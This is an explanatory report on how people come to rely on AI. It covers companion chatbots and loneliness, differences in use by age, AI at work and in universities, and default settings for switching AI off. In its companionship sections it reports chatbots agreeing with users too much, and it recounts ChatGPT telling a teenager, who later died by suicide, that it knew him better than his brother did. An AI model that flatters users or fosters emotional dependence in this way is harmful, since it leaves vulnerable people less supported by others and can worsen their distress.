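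In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, while 16% often or sometimes felt worse. One respondent, isolated by poor health, relied on AI for social needs. Someone in that position may have nobody else to talk to at midnight. But 35% of companion users said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much. Such agreement could comfort someone after a quarrel with a sister but leave the quarrel unresolved.

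People can feel relief after a conversation with an AI and still be lonelier in the long run. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but its researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led to companion use or followed from it. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* covered only a week, so it can't settle the question either.

*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of companion chatbot users, found no direct link between loneliness and session length. People with fewer social ties did use the chatbots more, though they may have turned to chatbots because they had few friends. Of the user types in the study, the two with the most problematic use were labeled "lonely" and "fulfilled", so trouble controlling use doesn't always go with loneliness.

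Using a chatbot for practical tasks might affect loneliness even if people don't confide in it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that two weeks without AI assistants made people slightly less lonely, although most of them had used AI mainly for productivity. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague how to word a difficult email, for example, also loses the conversation that would have followed.

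Averages can hide rare and terrible outcomes. Shi and colleagues cite the case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family told the US Senate about messages in which ChatGPT claimed to know him more deeply than his brother did. A single case can't show how common such harm is, but a trial of 981 adults who mostly talked for about five minutes a day would almost certainly miss a harm that affected one user in ten thousand.

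### Losing a favourite chatbot

When a company withdraws a model or changes how it responds, users can suddenly lose a confidant, as some Replika users felt they had. The Elon survey asked companion users how much they would miss discussing personal matters with AI if that became impossible. Overall, 24% answered a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up about 6% of American adults who use the internet.

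These are predictions, and people may misjudge how they would feel. The question was also about losing AI altogether, whereas people who lose one model can still use many others. One respondent expected to swap tools "with zero emotional response". Another called ChatGPT "Bestie" and counted it as a friend.

For that second kind of user, a replacement may not be enough. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, people came to feel almost as attached to Study Bot as to their own companions, but they found their own harder to replace and expected to be more upset without it. They had spoken to Study Bot only four times, so the difference might fade with longer use. Until then, even if the new chatbot wrote equally kind replies, they would lose something by switching that Ruth would not lose by changing her drafting tool.

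## How does reliance differ between age groups?

Young people are much more likely than old people to use AI, but it is far less clear that they depend on it more. Suppose Ruth, her 14-year-old nephew and her 71-year-old father all say in a survey that they use AI. Ruth uses it for ninety emails a day, her nephew makes pictures of his dog, and her father reads the summary above his Google results. Only Ruth would have much trouble if the tools stopped working. Asking how often they use AI might not single her out either, because her father may search the web several times a day.

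### Adults in the United States

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 US adults. The last column of the table shows daily users as a share of all users.

| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Use them daily, 2026 | Daily users as a share of users, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 to 29 | 55% | 66% | 31% | 47% |
| 30 to 49 | 41% | 61% | 34% | 56% |
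| 50 to 64 | 25% | 42% | 19% | 45% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% | 30% |

Adults under 30 are more than four times as likely as those over 65 to use a chatbot every day, mostly because so few older people use chatbots at all. Among chatbot users, those aged 50 to 64 are about as likely as those under 30 to use one daily, and people in their thirties and forties are the most likely to do so.

The 2024 and 2026 figures come from different questions, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. In 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. In 2026 it reported how many people "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up might say yes to the first question and no to the second, which would make the rise look smaller than it was. So the new wording probably didn't create the growth.

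Age matters more for some uses than for others:

| Age | Use chatbots for work (employed adults only) | For emotional support or advice | For companionship | Read AI summaries in search results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 to 29 | 41% | 20% | 7% | 72% |
| 30 to 49 | 43% | 13% | 6% | 68% |
| 50 to 64 | 29% | 4% | 2% | 59% |
| 65 and over | 18% | 2% | 1% | 38% |

Use of chatbots for emotional support declines most steeply with age, and the decline is still steep when only chatbot users are counted. About 30% of chatbot users under 30 have turned to one for emotional support, compared with about 9% of those over 65. In the one-year survey by Suh and colleagues, emotional use predicted problematic use better than frequency of use did, which is some reason to expect more problematic use among young people.

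Retirement can't fully explain why older people use chatbots less. Even among people over 65 who still have jobs, only 18% use chatbots for work, less than half the rate among workers under 50. These older workers may have different kinds of jobs, or see little point in learning a new tool shortly before they retire.

AI search summaries reach far more older people than chatbots do. Among people over 65, 14% weren't sure whether they read them. Someone who takes a pill with food because a summary recommended it has relied on AI, perhaps without knowing it, but reading a summary isn't reliance by itself.

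### Children and teenagers

The children's charity Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It defined AI broadly, to include search summaries, image generators and writing aids such as Grammarly. The table gives the main results by age from *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026).

| | 9 to 12 | 13 to 15 | 16 to 17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have used any AI | 81% | 89% | 92% |
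| Have used a chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Use any AI daily | 17% | 28% | 30% |
| Would ask a chatbot first for help with schoolwork | 14% | 25% | 38% |
| Show at least one sign of dependence (AI users only) | 25% | 28% | 36% |

Most children have tried AI by the age of 12, so the figure in the first row can't rise much. The figure in the fourth row, which comes closest to measuring default reliance, nearly triples. Only 5% of all the children would go to a chatbot first about feelings and personal problems.

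A child was counted as showing a sign of dependence if they said that a month without AI would be "somewhat" or "very" hard, agreed that homework was difficult to start or finish without it, or agreed that AI sometimes understood them better than most people do. Only 4% of AI users gave all three answers.

Older teenagers also use AI more often, and frequent users show more signs of dependence. Common Sense Media reports at least one sign in 52% of daily users, 25% of weekly users, 19% of monthly users and 10% of those who use AI less often. If only frequency mattered, about 26% of the youngest group and 31% of the oldest would show at least one sign. The actual figures are 25% and 36%, so frequency could explain a bit less than half of the difference between the two groups. The rest may come from harder homework or something else that changes between ages 9 and 17.

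A child who has always found it hard to start homework could truthfully agree with the statement in the homework question even if AI has changed nothing, and much of the research on dependence has the same weakness. Many users seem to be children like this. Among children who struggle to stay focused on assignments, 56% use AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of other children.

Even a perfect record of the boy's earlier abilities wouldn't show whether using AI had held him back. A child who began using AI at 9 couldn't write a history essay then, so if he still can't at 15, comparing him with his younger self shows no loss. The fairer comparison is with how well he would write at 15 if he had practised without AI. A survey can't make that kind of comparison, but the experiment in Turkish high schools did so over single lessons.

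Teenagers seem to use chatbots about as much as adults under 50 do. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 from autumn 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. Both figures are similar to Pew's for adults under 50. One in ten teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 45% didn't use chatbots for schoolwork.

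Surveys disagree much more about how many young people turn to AI for comfort or company. McClain and colleagues found that 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The share who had used a companion was higher still in Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), but Robb's slides on the same survey show that only a third of teenagers used one for social interaction and relationships. Gallup also found that a third of 15- to 22-year-olds across 16 countries used companions.

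Much of the disagreement probably comes from the survey questions. OPB quotes a 17-year-old who turns to a chatbot when she is "overwhelmed with a bunch of tasks" and asks it which to do first. If a survey asked whether she used AI for emotional support, she might say no. Pew also recruited its teenagers through their parents, which may have made some reluctant to report private conversations.

Young people who use AI when they are distressed report worse mental health, but JED's head of research warns that the survey can't show which causes which. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist who wasn't involved in the survey, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest each may contribute to the other.

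Few children seem devoted to chatbots. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes another Common Sense Media survey, of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. It found that 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot, but only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot". Asked to name the one platform they couldn't live without, 4% of all the children chose ChatGPT, while 66% of those aged 9 to 12 and 32% of teenagers chose YouTube. Because they could pick only one, the 4% excludes anyone who would struggle without ChatGPT but even more without YouTube. Still, the survey suggests that few American children depend on chatbots more than on other platforms.

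### Older adults

Estimates of how many older Americans use AI vary even more. In autumn 2025, AARP, an organisation for Americans over 50, found that 30% of that age group used AI, up from 18% a year earlier, and that 19% used platforms such as ChatGPT. AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026), published a few months later, found that almost eight in ten had used some form of AI. *Older adults are using AI*, an article by a researcher who worked with the University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging, gives a figure of 55%.

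These surveys can't all be using the same definition of AI use. One woman in *Navigating the World of AI* praised the AI that gives her Netflix recommendations. AARP also found that 48% of older adults use predictive text and automatic correction. If a survey counts features like these, almost anyone with a phone is an AI user.

This also affects who sets AI up. Phone makers switch on automatic correction by default, so nobody has to install it. AARP found that older adults would rather have AI built into tools they already own than adopt new products, and that few would pay for it. Their use could therefore grow a great deal through default settings, without many of them deciding to start. Others may have someone set AI up for them. If Ruth sets up a voice assistant for her father, he may come to need both the assistant and Ruth, because she is the one who can fix it.

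Any figure for people over 50 also combines very different groups. According to AARP, 47% of people in their fifties know about and use AI and chatbots, compared with 25% of those over 70. A 52-year-old with an office job probably has more in common with Ruth than with her father.

Older chatbot users are at least as likely as young ones to ask for medical advice, although the over-65s use chatbots less for almost everything else. In Pew's survey, 11% of the over-65s had asked a chatbot for medical advice, which is nearly half of the chatbot users in that age group, compared with about four in ten users under 30. Overreliance could also harm older people more, since a wrong answer about mixing medicines is a greater risk to someone who takes several.

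Many older people are wary of AI, which may protect them. AARP found that 69% of people over 50 were not comfortable sharing personal health information with an AI health tool. People over 50 were also much more interested in AI for translation (74%) and for home and public safety (71%) than for emotional support (38%). But Pew found that only 2 to 4% of Americans over 50 have used a chatbot for emotional support. If half of those interested tried it, this use would increase several times over.

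### Europe

The age gap looks wider in the European Union. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74. The survey sampled about 330,000 people, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). It covered creating text, images, code or videos, so it would have missed people who only read AI search summaries. Eurostat also collected its data in 2025, and older Americans' use was growing fast around then. Older Europeans may therefore be closer to older Americans than the 7% suggests.

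Ofcom, the British communications regulator, surveyed 7,533 adults in late 2025. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) puts AI use at 79% among those aged 16 to 24, 74% among those aged 25 to 34 and 54% among all adults. The overall figure was 31% a year earlier, according to the British broadband news site ISPreview, but Ofcom changed its method in between and calls its trends indicative. About 12% of British AI users had used it for conversation, rising to 19% among those aged 25 to 34, so the youngest adults don't always use AI the most, even for the purpose people most associate with them.

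In Europe, the age gap in generative AI use depends on the purpose. The Brussels Times' *AI use in young Europeans surges, widening gap with older generations* reports that 44.2% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI privately, compared with 25.1% of everyone aged 16 to 74. For formal education, the figures were 39.3% and 9.4%. For work, they were almost equal, at 15.8% and 15.1%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus youth among top AI users as generative tools surge in 2025* (2026). Eurostat attributes the similar work figures to many people under 25 not having a job yet.

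### Will the young keep using it?

A gap between young and old at one moment can have three kinds of cause. An *age effect* comes from a person's stage of life, such as being a student with homework. A *cohort effect* comes from when people were born, so it stays with them as they age. A *period effect* changes everyone's behaviour at about the same time, for example when a product improves or a company adds AI to something people already use.

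A large part of the recent growth must be a period effect. Use among Americans aged 30 to 49 rose by 20 points in two years. In that time, about a tenth of the group was replaced, as people who had been 28 and 29 entered it and people who had been 48 and 49 left. If the newcomers had used chatbots at the 2024 rate for under-30s (55%), and those who left had used them at the rate for people over 50 (25%), the exchange would have added 3 points. The other 17 would have to come from people in the birth years that stayed in the group answering differently in 2026, whether because they had taken up chatbots or because of the new wording.

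People also see AI summaries in search results without choosing to use AI. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults saw them often or extremely often in August 2026, up from 45% in 2025. People may be noticing the summaries more, or search engines may be showing more of them.

It is much harder to tell an age effect from a cohort effect. In Pew's 2026 survey, use falls by nearly 1 point for each extra year of age. Among all adults it rose from 33% to 49% in two years, or 8 points a year. Leaving out a constant, two simple formulas describe this pattern:

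- use = 8 × year − 1 × age
- use = 7 × year + 1 × birth year

In the first formula, getting older makes people use chatbots less. In the second, age has no effect, but later generations use them more. Because age is the year minus the birth year, both formulas give the same answer for every person in every year, so researchers could not tell them apart by running more surveys while the trends continue.

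The two formulas give different forecasts if the general rise in use stops. Under the first, today's 25-year-olds would use chatbots less each year, and by age 65 their rate would have fallen by 40 points, to about their grandparents' current rate. Under the second, they would keep the rate they had. The forecast therefore depends on why young people use AI, which the totals can't show.

People of different ages use generative AI for different purposes. Eurostat found that 62% of European users aged 16 to 24 use it for formal education, a reason that mostly disappears when they leave school or university. More than half of users in every age group from 25 to 64 use it for work. Students who get used to having AI draft essays may go on to have it draft reports at work. If so, leaving school would change what people use AI for but have little effect on how much they use it. Researchers could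 test this by following the same students into their first jobs.

Some people who don't use AI are not moving toward using it. In a Eurostat survey, 64% of European non-users said their main reason was that they didn't need it, and only 14% said it was that they weren't sure how to use it. These figures cover all ages, but they suggest that teaching people to use AI would not by itself close the gap between age groups.

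### Young adults who use AI and expect harm from it

Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group about AI, which suggests that their heavy use does not come mainly from enthusiasm. In Pew's February survey, 48% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35 to 39% of older groups. When asked about AI's effect on them personally, 37% expected harm and 20% expected benefit. People aged 30 to 49, who use chatbots about as much, were more evenly divided, at 30% and 26%.

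Only 28% of the over-65s expected personal harm, but only 17% expected personal benefit and 29% weren't sure. Among people who expected either harm or benefit, the over-65s were almost as likely as the under-30s to expect harm.

Teenagers are more hopeful about AI than adults under 30. McClain and colleagues found that 36% of those aged 13 to 17 expected AI to affect them positively and 15% negatively, nearly the reverse of the figures for the young adults. Worry about finding a first job could explain the difference, but that is a guess. The two surveys were also about five months apart and recruited people differently.

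Pessimism about the next 20 years could be about other people's use, or about jobs, but Pew also asked whether using chatbots helped or hurt people's own creativity. Among adults under 30, 20% thought it hurt and 25% thought it helped. Since a third of that age group doesn't use chatbots, about 30% of users that age think chatbots are making them less creative, compared with about 9% of users over 65.

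Young users who call themselves dependent on AI may be right, or they may have heard more warnings about dependence. McClain and colleagues asked teenagers who expected AI to harm society why, and a third mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking or creativity. Because warnings may affect how people describe themselves, questionnaire answers are hard to compare across ages. A 22-year-old who has read about declining skills may call herself dependent because she asks a chatbot for synonyms, while a 70-year-old man who can no longer fill in a form without one may never have considered himself dependent. Their answers would make the younger user look more dependent even if the older man had lost more ability.

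### Could older users be more dependent?

Problematic use isn't confined to students. Only three of the seven people who scored highest for it in the survey by Suh and colleagues were aged 18 to 25, and the man with five virtual lovers in ChatGPT was 50. These are far too few people to compare age groups.

Older people may also lose more than younger people if they have to give up AI. Suppose an older man who can no longer read small print has a voice assistant read his letters to him for ten minutes a day, while a student spends an hour a day with a chatbot, mostly on homework he could do with a friend. The older man might well require a larger payment to give up his AI, even though he uses it less. AARP found that 65% of people over 50 believe AI could help with daily activities and independence, and human help with these is expensive.

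As with glasses, a high price would mean that losing the assistant would hurt him more than his minutes of use suggest, not that it had harmed him. To find out whether he is typical, researchers would need to offer people of different ages real money to go without an assistant. They would also have to make a special effort to recruit older users, because at Pew's rate of 7%, a random sample of 1,000 Americans over 65 would include only about 70 daily chatbot users.

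## How does reliance spread through jobs and education?

About half of American employees now use AI at work, but it assists only about 6% of working hours. Use ranges from about four in five software developers to one in ten practical nurses. One person's AI use can also make work for people who never chose to use it. For example, a teacher who has never opened a chatbot may still have to work out which students used one for their essays.

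### Many users, few hours

Surveys of AI at work give very different figures depending on how much use they count. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* summarises the trend. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the same survey down by occupation and task. The polling company Gallup publishes its own figures in *Artificial Intelligence*.

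| Measure | Share | Source and date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup, August 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | Bick and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% | The FRED Blog, second quarter of 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at work a few times a week or more | 32% | Gallup, August 2026 |
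| Employees who use it daily | 16% | Gallup, August 2026 |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% | The FRED Blog, second quarter of 2026 |
| Working hours that people say it saves | 2.2% | The FRED Blog, second quarter of 2026 |

The last two rows cover everyone's hours, including those of people who never use AI. If users and non-users work equally long weeks, the 39% who had used AI in the past week used it for about 16% of their working time, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found a similar figure, a median of five hours a week among people who used it for work.

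A minority of users rely on AI for work much more heavily than the rest. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American AI users what share of their work AI supported. The average answer was about 20% and the median was 10%, but 12% of people said more than half. These are rough guesses, and some contradict earlier answers. Just over half of the sample had said they didn't use AI for work, so the median would have been zero if all of them had then answered zero.

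An accountant who uses AI for only one hour a week might still depend on it if it writes the spreadsheet formulas she needs for the other 39.

The share of workers who had used AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, and the share of work hours spent using AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Growth in the number of users would account for nearly three-quarters of the increase in hours, since the share would have reached 5.7% if the users of 2026 had used AI for the same share of their time as the users of 2024. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but the rest of the increase may not be real. The survey changed its questions about time after August 2024, and Bick and colleagues found that average hours of AI use among people who use it for work have been flat since that November. Experienced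 users could still be using AI more if newcomers, who use it little, are keeping the average flat.

It is also unclear whether the number of users is still growing. Hartley and colleagues surveyed 25,146 American workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. The share using generative AI at work rose from about 30% to the mid-to-high 30s during 2025, then levelled off. Both teams ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", but they recruit from different online panels, and only Hartley's includes people over 65. Hartley and colleagues cite falling Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" as further evidence of a plateau, but this evidence is weak because people who use a chatbot every day have little need to search for it.

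### Leaders, managers and everyone else

Senior staff use AI more often than the people below them. The table combines figures from Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* and a February 2026 Gallup study of organisations that provide AI tools. "Individual contributors" are employees who don't manage anyone.

| Use AI a few times a week or more | 2023 | Second quarter of 2026 | Where the employer provides AI tools |
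| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders | 17% | 51% | 67% |
| Managers | 15% | 36% | 52% |
| Individual contributors | 9% | 26% | 46% |

Gallup reports a widening gap in frequent AI use between leaders and individual contributors. It has tripled from 8 to 25 percentage points, though leaders are still about twice as likely to be frequent users, as they were in 2023. Where employers provide the tools, leaders are only about one and a half times as likely, so unequal access may explain some of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the work itself, since leaders spend their days writing, planning and talking to people, while individual contributors include shelf stackers as well as analysts. In late 2025, Gallup found frequent use among 40% of employees whose jobs could be done remotely and 17% of those whose jobs could not.

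Occupations differ even more than ranks. These are the shares who use generative AI for work, according to Bick and colleagues, who pooled four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026:

| Occupation | Use generative AI for work |
| --- | --- |
| Computer programmers | 81% |
| Chief executives | 80% |
| Software developers | 79% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% |
| Data entry keyers | 27% |
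| Medical secretaries | 17% |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% |

Figures for small occupations are rough because the researchers required only 20 respondents per occupation. The researchers also missed people who didn't realise they were using AI, such as those who accept suggested sentences in an email program.

### Office staff

Surveys like these show what people use AI for now, not what they handed over first, but comparing infrequent users with frequent ones gives some evidence of the order. In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp reports that 51% of Americans who use AI at work use it for writing and editing, and 49% for search or research. Only 9% of infrequent users and 21% of frequent ones use it to manage tasks, schedules or projects. Kemp calls writing and research common entry points. This is consistent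 with people starting with drafts and handing over scheduling later, but frequent users may simply have more meetings to arrange.

A person who asks an AI for a draft can check it fairly easily because she knows what she wanted to say, but a calendar that an agent has filled is harder to check. Workers still seem to do most formal checking without AI. Bick and colleagues report that only 8% of workers whose jobs include checking documents for accuracy or compliance use AI for that task.

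The low figures for receptionists and medical secretaries are surprising, because their work looks well suited to AI. Based on what AI can do, Bick and colleagues would have predicted that 54% of receptionists use it, but only 8% do. Hartley and colleagues also found less use in office and administrative jobs than they expected. Possible reasons include confidential records, fixed procedures and little freedom to choose tools. In this respect Ruth is more like a chief executive than a receptionist, because she has her own inbox and nobody tells her how to answer it.

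### Software developers

The order in which AI programming tools appeared suggests how programmers' reliance on them may have grown. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, proposed the next few lines as a programmer typed. Chatbots could then write a whole function or explain an error, and agents such as Claude Code now write, run and test programs. Programmers need not have gone through all these stages, and someone who started work this year may have begun with an agent.

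Programmers also check different things now. With Copilot, they could read each suggestion before accepting it. With an agent, they might approve a plan and look at the result, or approve each action, though Claude Code users rarely refused one. Catching a mistake in the finished program takes debugging skill, which suffered most when Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned with AI.

Some workers who use AI take on new work supervising it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024 and asked what new tasks they had because of AI chatbots. Software developers mentioned giving coding assistants feedback and examples from their own projects. Across all 11 occupations, about 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers listed involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. This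 figure is a share of tasks, not of working time. Most users listed no new tasks, and even in workplaces that actively promoted chatbots, only about 17% of users had taken on any.

### Nurses

In late 2025, 41% of healthcare workers used AI at least occasionally, compared with 46% of all employees, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*. That 41% covers managers and billing staff as well as those who care for patients. Bick and colleagues found that only 10% of licensed practical and vocational nurses, who give basic care under supervision, used generative AI for work.

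Paperwork is probably the first thing that clinical staff hand over to AI. In the survey, 15% of workers who prepare health or medical documents used AI for that task, compared with 4% of those who evaluate patients' conditions. Nobody used it to take patients' measurements or collect specimens. These rates cover everyone who does each task, not just nurses. They exclude systems such as those that mark growths during a colonoscopy, because the survey covered only AI that creates text, images, audio or video.

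Only the nurse who saw the patient can check an AI-drafted note against her own memory, since a nurse on the next shift would have to go back to the patient. So the note's safety depends mostly on one person's check at the end of a long shift, and none of these surveys measured how carefully people do it.

### From one task to the next

People who use AI for one part of their job tend to use it for others. Bick and colleagues found that the task alone explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, while the task and the individual worker together explain 44%.

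This could mean that using AI for one task leads people to use it for the next, as it did for a few minutes in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. Or some people may just like new tools. To distinguish between these explanations, Bick and colleagues looked at the other tasks in each person's job. Suppose two office workers both arrange meetings, but one also writes research reports, which people often do with AI, while the other sorts parcels. If the report writer is more likely to use AI for meetings too, a liking for new tools is a less likely explanation, because the comparison is based on the workers' duties rather than their choices.

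By this method, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a person's other tasks done with AI raises their chance of using it for a given task by 5 to 7 points. Using AI at work also seems to raise the chance of using it at home, by about 50 points, with a margin of error from roughly 25 to 76.

Bick and colleagues think people learn how to use AI once and then apply it widely. That is plausible, but access could also matter, since the report writer may work for a company that gives everyone a chatbot and the parcel sorter may not. The researchers only partly dealt with this by comparing people within broad groups of occupations. They couldn't test it reliably within detailed occupations because duties varied too little. If they are right, the first email a chatbot wrote for Ruth made her more likely to ask for help with her tax return too.

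### Students and teachers

In a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates, 95% used AI in some way, up from 66% two years earlier, and 94% had used generative AI for assessed work. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports the poll, which was conducted for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. Kortext, which sells digital textbooks and AI study tools, sponsored it.

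| Have ever used generative AI in preparing assessed work to | Share of students |
| --- | --- |
| Explain concepts | 61% |
| Summarise an article | 49% |
| Suggest ideas for research | 40% |
| Structure their thoughts | 39% |
| Generate text that they then edited themselves | 25% |
| Generate text that they included directly | 12% |

The 94% figure is a poor measure of how much students rely on AI, because it includes anyone who once asked a chatbot to explain a term. A better measure comes from asking students how they usually work. In response, 37% said they used AI more than traditional sources such as textbooks and lecture notes, and 34% said the opposite. Only 8% mostly used AI and rarely used anything else. The share of students who paste AI text directly into assessed work is still small, but it has grown from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in the latest survey.

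Universities seem to have responded to students' AI use more than they prompted it. The share of students who felt that their institution encouraged AI use rose from 28% to 36% in a year, but about as many disagreed. Only 14% cited this encouragement as a reason for using AI, while 47% cited better work and 45% cited saving time. The share whose institution provides AI tools has risen faster, from 9% in 2024 to 38%.

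University teachers use AI less than students do. Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026), in *Are they just delegating?*, cite a 20-country survey in which 41% of teachers used it at least monthly and 33% never had. They also asked 236 teachers and students at German universities the same questions. Students used AI slightly more often, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. The groups differed more in how much they handed over, with students rating AI's contribution to the result about 16 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap was widest for finding information, and teachers used AI more often only for translation. Most such comparisons ask each group different questions, so this one is unusually direct. However, the students came from a paid online survey site and may be keener on digital tools than most.

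### When one person's use makes work for another

Suppose Ruth's tenants start writing their complaints with chatbots. The letters get longer and cite housing law, so Ruth, who used to skim them in a minute, starts asking her own chatbot what the tenants want. Their use of AI has increased hers. To show that this happens, researchers need evidence that one side's AI use created extra work for the other, and that the other side responded by using AI too. The evidence for the extra work is much better than the evidence for the response.

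Chatbots can create work even for people who don't use them. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 10% of Danish teachers who had never used an AI chatbot had new work because of chatbots, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use. Across all 11 occupations in the study, the figure for non-users was 4%. In the HEPI survey, 65% of students said that their institution had changed assessment a lot in response to AI, up from 56% a year earlier. Some students have also changed their behaviour. One told Stephenson and Armstrong about the anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays in case they "flag up as AI", even without having used AI for the work.

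None of this shows that teachers have begun to mark with AI because students write with it. A university can also respond to students' use of AI by moving an essay into an exam hall, which would reduce both students' and teachers' reliance on it.

Teachers may also be responding to an overestimate of how much students use AI. Albers and colleagues paid teachers and students bonuses for accurately guessing how much the other group used AI, and both groups guessed too high. The typical guess was off by about 26 points on the 100-point scale. Students assumed that teachers used AI about as much as they themselves did. Albers and colleagues suggest that this belief could make students feel more justified in using AI, but they didn't test this.

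In hiring, applicants and recruiters each have a reason to respond to the other. Recruiters now process about 291 applications for every hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby in Axios (2026). AI makes applying much quicker, but a weaker job market or simpler application forms would also increase the number. The comparison also starts well before ChatGPT existed.

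The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when the site gave some workers a tool that writes cover letters. Those workers' letters matched the job posts more closely. Applicants with closely matched letters had been more likely to hear back, but that link weakened by 52% after the tool arrived. Employers responded to applicants' AI use by giving less weight to letters and more to work histories, rather than by adopting AI themselves.

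Influence may also run in the other direction. HRO Today reports a survey by Clutch, a business directory, in which 80% of job seekers had changed their writing style to get past AI screening tools. In the same survey, 84% used AI to edit their résumés, though the survey doesn't show that screening was the reason. Fortune (2025) describes a report by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, that suggests job seekers may see AI as "leveling the playing field" when companies use it to filter applications. Greenhouse has an interest in the subject because employers who feel swamped by applications written with AI are its likely customers.

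It is plausible, but not established, that people use AI to summarise long documents because other people use AI to write them. Bick and colleagues found that American workers most often use AI for reading documents to gather technical information and for preparing research reports. In each case, 61% of the workers who do the task use AI for it. But technical documents were long and dull before chatbots, and half of British undergraduates have used AI to summarise articles, many of which must have been written without it. A company could test the idea by giving a writing assistant to a random half of its report writers, then checking whether their reports grew longer and whether their readers began to summarise more.

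If the link is real, it could leave both sides worse informed. Suppose a surveyor has six notes about one of Ruth's flats and asks a chatbot to turn them into a proper report. The report is nine pages long, so Ruth asks her own chatbot for the main points. It gives her five, leaving out the note about damp in the back bedroom. Ruth thinks she has all the main points, so she won't look for another, and the surveyor thinks he has told her about the damp.

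## Can a person switch AI off in the products they use?

People can sometimes switch AI off, but it can take many steps. Microsoft lets people turn off Copilot, its AI assistant, in Word and Excel on a computer, but they have to do it in each app on each device. Google offers no way to turn off the AI summaries in its search results. Ruth can avoid a chatbot by not opening it, but these features were added to products she had long been using.

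### Why people leave settings alone

If Ruth has never turned Copilot off, it may be because she likes it, finds the setting too much trouble to look for, never thinks about it, or assumes that Microsoft turned it on because most people are better off with it. An easier switch would help if the setting is too much trouble to find, and a reminder would help if she never thinks about it. If she trusts Microsoft's default, she might reconsider on learning that Microsoft charges more for plans that include Copilot.

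Defaults can greatly change people's choices. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes a study in which 82% of participants agreed to be organ donors when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. So many people who didn't agree under the second default would have done so if asked. White also cites a study in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up.

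*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, a default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.53 to 0.83. If two options are equally popular overall, roughly 63% of people choose one of them when it is the default, and 37% choose it when the other one is. That 26-point gap is well below the 40 points in the organ donation study. The results also varied widely, and defaults had a stronger effect when people saw them as advice or as the status quo. White concludes that default effects are smaller and less consistent than the early studies suggested.

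These studies predate AI assistants. The closest comparison is probably a field experiment on search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) made some American desktop users of Google choose a search engine, changed the default to Bing for others, and paid others to try Bing.

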